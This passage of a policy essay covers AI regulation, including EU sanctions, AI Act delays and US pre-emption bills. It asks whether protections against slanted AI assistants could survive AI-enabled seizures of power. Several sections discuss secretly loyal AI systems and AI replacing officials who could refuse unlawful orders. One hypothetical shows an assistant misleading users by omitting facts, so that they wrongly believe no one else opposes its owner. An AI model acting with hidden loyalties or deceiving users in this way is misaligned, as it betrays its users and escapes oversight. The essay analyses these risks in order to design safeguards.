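The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. A company that earns over 7% of its turnover in the EU would lose more revenue from a year's exclusion than it would pay in the maximum fine. For example, a company with a turnover of $50 billion that earned 20% of it in the EU would lose $10 billion a year. Because the loss continues for as long as the exclusion does, the company also has a reason to fix the problem quickly.

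Some evidence suggests that this works. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored access about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. In China, ByteDance and Alibaba also gave up a feature, apparently to avoid trouble with their regulator.

Exclusion is therefore the stronger sanction, but it is harder to use. Millions of people would lose a tool they rely on for work, and the woman in the example would probably blame the regulator. The United States might retaliate, since EU fines on American technology companies have already annoyed President Trump. A freely downloadable model also can't be recalled from people who have a copy. Regulators would probably threaten exclusion more often than they imposed it, and the threat would be credible only against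 a company that needed European customers.

### Changes to the EU's rules

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 to simplify it. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the changes delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, to December 2027, for stand-alone uses and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not weaken any rule already in force, and they added the two bans on sexual images described earlier.

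The case for delay is fairly good. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the lawmakers' reasons, which include late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Companies can't follow unfinished standards, and legal duties protect few people if no regulator can check them. Small companies would also have had to pay lawyers to guess what compliance meant.

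The drawback is that some protections against political manipulation will arrive later. The Act classes AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote as high-risk, but their developers will not have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight until after France's presidential election in April 2027. The delay makes little difference to the assistant example, because an assistant for everyday questions is not intended to influence votes, and the ban on manipulation applies regardless.

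Critics are more worried about weak enforcement than about the delay. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the Commission's requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The letter's signatories also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. In the assistant example, such checks would help more than an earlier deadline, since the owner is unlikely to declare a slant.

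### Federal efforts to override American state laws

In the United States, Congress can override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on such laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so supporters of a moratorium have continued to seek one from Congress.

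A draft bill from June 2026, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft from September would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies, letting the federal government block unsafe models, and overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

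Neither draft seems to have become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Any bill the outgoing Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, so supporters would have to start again with a less friendly majority.

The best argument for pre-emption is that a model is the same product in every state. Fifty sets of rules on how to train it could conflict, and large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. A federal regulator could also hire experts whom most states can't afford. If it had the power to block a model, as it would under the Senate draft, it could protect people better than a state that can only demand reports.

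The states have acted while Congress has not. The House draft would probably stop California from enforcing its law on internal use, because that law targets model developers. It probably wouldn't affect the companion chatbot laws in New York and California, which concern how companies offer a product. It probably wouldn't affect the attorneys general's lawsuits against OpenAI either, because they don't depend on AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

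Having several enforcers also helps, just as having several AI advisors does. If the assistant's owner were on good terms with the federal government, an attorney general in a state run by another party could still investigate. A compromise would be to set one federal standard for how companies develop models and let every state's attorney general enforce it. Companies would then follow one set of rules, and if one official ignored a breach, others could still act.

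## Whether a protection can outlast those who hold AI-enabled power

AI-enabled power is control over people or institutions that rests on control of advanced AI systems. A government, a developer or a small group could hold it. Sharing enforcement among several officials helps only while at least one of them is able and willing to act, and some owners of AI systems might be powerful enough to ensure that none are. A protection that didn't work against those who hold AI-enabled power would fail where people needed it most.

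### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Every protection depends on people or institutions willing to enforce it.
2. Someone with enough AI-enabled power can replace the enforcers, bypass them or persuade them to give way.
3. Someone whom a protection hinders will want to do so.
4. So no protection binds such a person for long.

In a harder version, the holder of power does not interfere with parliament, the courts or elections. Assistants make people more deferential, like the woman in the assistant example, until most voters see the law against slanted assistants as a nuisance. Parliament repeals it after an open debate, and most people sincerely approve.

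The first premise is nearly right. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, call constitutions mere "parchment barriers" and ask who would stop a leader determined to ignore one. Constitutional judges have no army, so only citizens or members of the elite acting together could stop such a leader.

Technical protections are a partial exception. If thousands of people have downloaded a fair model, their copies will keep giving fair answers as long as somebody runs them, whatever the developer later decides.

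### Replacing the people who could refuse

People who seize or abuse power have always needed others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems did these people's work and obeyed whoever controlled them, few people would be in a position to refuse. The paper also warns of secretly loyal systems, which seem to serve an institution but would side with one person or group when it mattered.

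The more people an illegal scheme needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or expose it. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the others. If the scheme needs 200 people, the chance that all of them go along is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. If it needs five, the chance is about 90%. People's decisions aren't independent in practice, since one refusal encourages others and one threat can silence a whole office. Even so, an owner who needs five people to slant an assistant is much less likely to be refused or exposed than one who needs 200.

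Two papers explain why officials refuse unlawful orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that legal limits work through what officials expect of one another. Refusing an order to violate someone's rights is much safer if colleagues will refuse too. Human rights laws can coordinate these expectations if the laws are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated democracy, constitutional stability, and the rule of law*, point to what officials expect of future governments. A later, law-abiding government will not enforce the current one's unlawful acts, so a police chief can't count on keeping any reward for obeying.

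The threat of losing a pension or standing trial would not restrain an AI system in the way it can restrain an official. A developer could train the system to refuse unlawful orders, and it might then refuse more reliably than a frightened official would. But whoever controlled the training could also train the system to obey such orders.

The second premise is therefore plausible for someone who controls both the AI systems and the jobs they take over. Nobody is in that position yet, because armies, courts and tax offices still consist mostly of people. A ruler would have to replace many of them before he could do without the rest. People might notice this happening, unless each replacement looked like ordinary cost-cutting.

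### Getting round a court

A ruler doesn't have to replace every enforcer. In Peru in the 1990s, three judges were enough.

Opposition in the legislature kept Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, from amending the constitution, as Elkins and colleagues recount, so he oversaw a new one in 1993. It let a president serve two terms in a row. In 1996 his supporters in Congress passed a law that allowed him a third. Three of the seven judges on the Constitutional Tribunal held that this law could not apply to him, and in May 1997 Congress dismissed all three. The tribunal stayed open and formally kept its powers, but its four remaining judges could not provide the six votes needed to strike down a law. Fujimori ran for a third term in 2000 and won.

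The capture lasted about three and a half years. In September 2000, a small cable channel showed a video of Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribing an opposition congressman. By the end of November, Congress had reinstated the judges and Fujimori had resigned by fax from Japan.

Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief in the 1990s, kept careful records of his bribes. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses them to show that he paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much as a judge or a politician. It concludes that the news media were the strongest check on the government. One reason may be that everyone who watches a broadcast knows that many other people are watching it too. An AI assistant answers each person separately, so a million people may learn the same fact from it without knowing that the others have learned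 it.

Peru supports the sceptic's second premise, since bypassing the court was easy. It supports the conclusion less, because Fujimori's power depended on many people and collapsed when they deserted him. A ruler with obedient AI systems would depend on fewer people.

### How long constitutional limits last

The best evidence on how long legal limits last comes from constitutions, which are meant to be harder to change than ordinary laws. Elkins and colleagues recorded 792 new constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. They lasted 17 years on average. Half had ended within 18 years, and about 19% could be expected to last 50 years. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same researchers, puts the median lifespan at 19 years. The average lifespan has also fallen, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years since.

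How long a constitution lasts is a poor measure of how long any one rule in it lasts, so these figures support the sceptic less than they seem to. A rule can outlast its constitution because new constitutions usually copy a good deal from old ones. Across 92 features, the correlation between a new constitution and its predecessor was 0.53. Rules can also be removed without replacing the constitution, as when presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got limits on their own re-election lifted by amendment.

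The researchers estimate that an easily amended constitution has a 70% chance of reaching the age of 50, while one that is hard to amend has a 13% chance. They think this is because ambitious leaders adapt a flexible constitution and scrap a rigid one. A country may well be better off if its constitution is adapted rather than scrapped. But if a leader amends away the rule against slanted assistants, it doesn't help the woman much that the rest of the constitution survives.

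Legitimacy seems to help particular rules more. Elkins and colleagues attribute the survival of Mexico's one-term limit for presidents largely to wide respect for its 1917 constitution. Brazil's 1934 constitution also blocked a president's re-election, but it was three years old and had few defenders when Getúlio Vargas replaced it. Approval by a referendum or an elected convention made constitutions last longer in democracies, but not in dictatorships. The risk of replacement stayed fairly high until a constitution was almost 50 years old.

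That is discouraging for protections against AI manipulation, which are all new. The EU's ban has applied for less than two years, and few of the people it protects know what it prohibits. The historical record may also make protections look more durable than they will be, since every ruler in it needed far more human help than a future one might.

### Resistance as a coordination problem

Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that constitutional limits last without an external enforcer when officials find it in their own interest to respect them. This depends on whether citizens can coordinate to punish an official who oversteps.

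A simple game shows the difficulty. Two groups of citizens each decide whether to resist a ruler who has broken a limit. If both resist, the ruler backs down and each group gets 7. A group that resists alone fails and gets −4. A group that gives in gets 2 whatever the other does. If a group thinks that the other will resist with probability p, it does better to resist when

7p − 4(1 − p) > 2, which means p > 6/11, or about 55%.

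The game has two stable outcomes. Both groups resist if each expects the other to resist, and both give in if each expects the other to give in. Both would rather resist together, but neither can bring that about alone.

Suppose each group is 60% confident that the other will resist. Resisting is then worth 2.6 on average, more than the 2 from giving in. If the ruler reduces this confidence to 50%, resisting is worth only 1.5 and both groups give in, even though their values haven't changed and they dislike what he did as much as before.

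Rewards and punishments change how much confidence the groups need.

| What changes | New payoff | Confidence needed to resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | 55% |
| The ruler punishes lone resisters more harshly | −10 for resisting alone | 71% |
| The ruler pays a group to stay quiet | 5 for giving in | 82% |
| Courts or donors protect lone resisters | −1 for resisting alone | 38% |

The last row suggests that protecting whistleblowers and dissidents from punishment may do more to help a rule last than tightening its wording, because people then need less trust in one another before they act.

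Suppose the woman in the assistant example still wants a say over her town's cameras. She asks her assistant whether the next town meeting is worth attending. It answers truthfully that eleven people came to the last one and that the council ignored a petition in spring. It leaves out that 300 people signed another petition in autumn. Her neighbours get similar answers, and they all stay at home, each believing the others don't care.

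Misleading a user about how many people oppose the assistant's owner would probably be quicker than changing her principles, and few protections would catch it. The assistant says nothing about the owner's record, so an auditor who counted the good and bad decisions it mentioned would find nothing wrong. The auditor would also have to ask the assistant how many people oppose the owner and compare its answers with surveys.

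Lower confidence doesn't always weaken resistance, though. Before a march in Hong Kong, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues told students how many of their fellow students planned to go (*Protests as Strategic Games*, 2019). Those who learned that more planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, perhaps because they felt less needed. A ruler who persuaded people that nobody else would march might therefore provoke a few of them to march. The two-group game probably fits best where a lone resister, such as an official who refuses an order, faces serious punishment.

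### What helps people to coordinate

Talking helps people resist a ruler together. In Cason and Mui's *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, which studied a laboratory version of this problem, players could send each other non-binding messages. Communication could also help deter the leader in a related experiment of theirs, where small groups made the decisions instead of individuals and a leader could gain by favouring one group of subordinates at another's expense. People therefore need ways to talk that the ruler doesn't control. If one company's assistant drafts, summarises and sorts most of their messages, they may lose some of this advantage even if they keep the right to speak.

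Laws also help even before anyone goes to court, because people can use them to judge what counts as overstepping. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe law as a way to coordinate punishments that ordinary people impose, such as refusing to cooperate or damaging someone's reputation. They argue that this works only if the rules are, among other things, open, clear and stable. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* likewise lists clear public limits on rulers among the conditions for a constitution that enforces itself.

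The EU's ban on manipulation is hard for people to rally around because two citizens who both think an assistant has manipulated them may disagree about whether it appreciably impaired their ability to decide and whether the harm was significant. A rule that an assistant must not hide its owner's failures covers less, but people could recognise a breach and expect others to recognise it too.

Coordination can work even when the ruler's own supporters have to take part. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Weingast describes the American election of 1800. The governing Federalists had used their powers in ways that made Jefferson and Madison think the constitution had failed. Enough Federalist voters agreed that this was illegitimate and changed sides to vote out President John Adams. They could do this because they had sources of information that the government did not control.

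### A public that votes its protection away

The harder version of the sceptical argument is that no one would want to resist. Whether this could happen depends on how far AI assistants can shift opinion and how much support the protection has at the start.

Suppose 60% of voters support a ban on slanted assistants and opinions follow a bell curve. The average voter is then about 0.25 standard deviations (SD) to the supporting side of the point between support and opposition. To reduce support to 50%, whoever holds power would have to move every voter by that much, more than seven times the 0.034 SD that Velez and colleagues measured after eight weeks of covert argument. If repeal needed two thirds of voters, the required shift would be about 0.68 SD, or 20 times the measured effect.

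The highest of the earlier rough estimates for a year of covert influence was 0.22 SD, which would reduce support from 60% to about 51%. A protection that popular would probably survive one year of such influence but might not survive three. A protection that began with 51% support could lose its majority from the effect already measured.

These figures may make repeal look harder than it is. Parliaments often change obscure laws without anyone changing their mind, because hardly any voters are paying attention. Someone in power might need only a public that doesn't care, and most people already lack strong views about AI regulation.

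Requiring a delay before a protection can be changed could help it last. Sweden changes its constitution only if parliament votes for the same text twice, with an election in between. In the social-media trial by Velez and colleagues, more than four fifths of the effect had gone after about nine weeks, so the effects of a brief manipulation campaign before the first vote might have worn off by the second. But if the assistants stay slanted between the votes, the delay only gives them more time to influence people. Access to assistants from other owners throughout this period would be more useful.

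It is unclear how much the voters' sincere approval is worth, because, like the woman's new principle, it rests on facts that someone else selected. Yet an official who overruled voters on this ground would be claiming to know their minds better than they do, the same claim prosecutors in Rome made about Aldo Braibanti's partner.

Evidence about the process is a better basis for stepping in. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election over a covert online campaign, mainly on TikTok, and the country voted again in May 2025. Critics objected that nobody had shown how many votes the campaign changed. When reviewing a repeal, a court could first ask whether the assistants had misrepresented the arguments, which an auditor can measure. If they had, the court could order publication of the audit results and a second vote, then accept the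 voters' decision. This remedy needs an independent court, so it would have failed in Peru after May 1997.

### Rivals, self-interest and early rules

Power is relative, so the second premise is true only of someone whose rivals are much weaker. Several companies and governments now have advanced AI, and each has reasons to expose the others. Limits on rulers are also easier to sustain when all sides expect open conflict to be damaging and none would have a large advantage in it. This condition may hold if AI capabilities stay roughly balanced, but it won't if one developer or state gets far ahead. Rivals may also choose not to expose or challenge each other where their interests agree.

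The third premise is too strong, because rulers sometimes want limits on themselves. After England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown accepted that Parliament was supreme. Hadfield and Weingast cite this as an institution that made a government's promises credible. A government that keeps its promises can borrow more easily. Would-be rulers have a similar reason to accept limits before they win power. Followers prefer a leader they can hold to his word, so a leader who answers to a court or council of his supporters can recruit more followers.

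AI companies depend on customers, staff, investors and chip suppliers. A company that let outsiders test its assistant for slant might win customers who worry about whose interests the assistant serves. But people accept limits on themselves only as long as they need others. A small group that had seized power and used AI systems for most of its work would need few lenders or followers. Self-interest is therefore least reliable as a restraint on such a group, which most needs restraining.

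A stronger reply is that a protection may not have to outlast anyone, because rules adopted early can affect who gains the power to defeat the enforcers. The sceptical argument starts with someone who already has that power. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments set rules for powerful AI systems in advance and check them for secret loyalties. If governments also bought AI for their courts, police and armies from different suppliers, one hidden loyalty would not give anyone control of all three. Regulators can enforce such rules now, while companies still need their permission to sell.

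This reply also has limits. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, observes that self-enforcing constitutions often form out of crises. If countries wait for a crisis before adopting strong rules on AI, the crisis may be the seizure of power that the rules were supposed to prevent. Early rules can also help the wrong people. For example, a licence that only two companies could afford would bring both closer to the kind of power it was meant to prevent.

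### A guarantee that nobody could repeal

Since repeal is one of the main dangers, legislators might try to make a protection permanent. Germany's constitution already forbids amendments that would abolish human dignity or democracy.

The objection to a permanent guarantee is that it would impose today's values on everyone who comes later. Zachary Elkins told the Illinois News Bureau that Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire often because the dead should not rule the living. Ideas about what counts as manipulation also change. Legislators in 1900 might well have classed arguments for gay rights as corruption of the mind, and a permanent ban based on their definition would have stopped later generations from hearing the arguments that changed their views.

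A constitution that cannot adjust to the times forces people to replace it, according to *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, from the Comparative Constitutions Project. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 banned all amendments for ten years, but the country had a new one by 1831. Replacement was possible because people enforced the old rules and could stop doing so. If AI systems enforced a guarantee and nobody could retrain them, people could no longer abandon it. Rigidity is therefore a much more serious objection to AI enforcement than it was to paper constitutions.

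Legislators could reduce the problem by entrenching people's means of changing their minds and leaving the rest to ordinary law. A constitution might guarantee that people can consult advisors with different owners, find out what an assistant leaves out about its owner, and vote again. Penalties, definitions of manipulation and lists of banned techniques would stay easy to amend.

Even this guarantee isn't neutral, because it favours people who want to examine reasons for themselves, while some religious communities regard deference to a teacher as a virtue. But members of such a community could still defer to their teacher, and the woman in the assistant example could still defer to the owner after seeing all 100 decisions. The guarantee would fix one value, that people should be able to reconsider, and leave most others open to revision.

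### Six protections against three holders of power

The table shows what each protection depends on and what would probably fail first against a government, a developer, or a small group that had already seized power.

| Protection | What it depends on | Government | Developer | Small group after a seizure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU ban on manipulation | Regulators and proof of significant harm | Coverage, if it claims national security | Proof of harm | The regulator's independence |
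| Rights over one's mind | Independent judges | Appointments to the courts | Coverage, since most such rights bind states | The courts |
| Disclosure | Honest notices that people read | Honesty, if no one can check | Users' attention | The duty itself |
| Training limits | Whoever controls training | The developer's freedom to refuse orders | The developer's own willingness | Control of the model |
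| Plurality of advisors | Independent owners and users who consult several | The owners' independence | Users' habits | Rivals' access to computing power |
| Persuasion audits | Access, secret questions and someone to act on the results | Access | Tests that resemble ordinary use | Freedom to publish |

Most of the entries for a developer are practical weaknesses that a determined legislature could reduce. It could drop the requirement of significant harm, make rights enforceable against private companies, or give auditors access to transcripts. Training limits are the exception, because the company controls them.

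A protection against a government depends more on the independence of the people who enforce it than on its wording. A regulator who found that a ministry had slanted an AI assistant might owe their job to the same government. Foreign courts, foreign companies and opposition parties are harder for a government to control, so protections that involve them should last longer than those that rely on one national office. A government can still block foreign assistants, as China does with many foreign websites, but citizens can see the block and react to it together, which they cannot do with a secret slant.

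After a group seizes power, the legal protections would probably all fail at about the same time, because each depends on courts or officials whom the group can dismiss. Downloaded copies of fair models might survive longest. If the group controlled the data centres, it could shut down rival assistants within hours, but it would have to search homes and offices to find private copies. These copies would be older and less capable than the group's own models, but people could still use them to find out what the constitution used to say.

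A woman who asks a private copy about the new rulers learns something true, but she doesn't find out whether her neighbours have asked too. The cable channel in Peru did not have this drawback. In the two-group game, resisting makes sense for her only if she is at least 55% confident that others will resist, and she has to talk to them to get that confidence.
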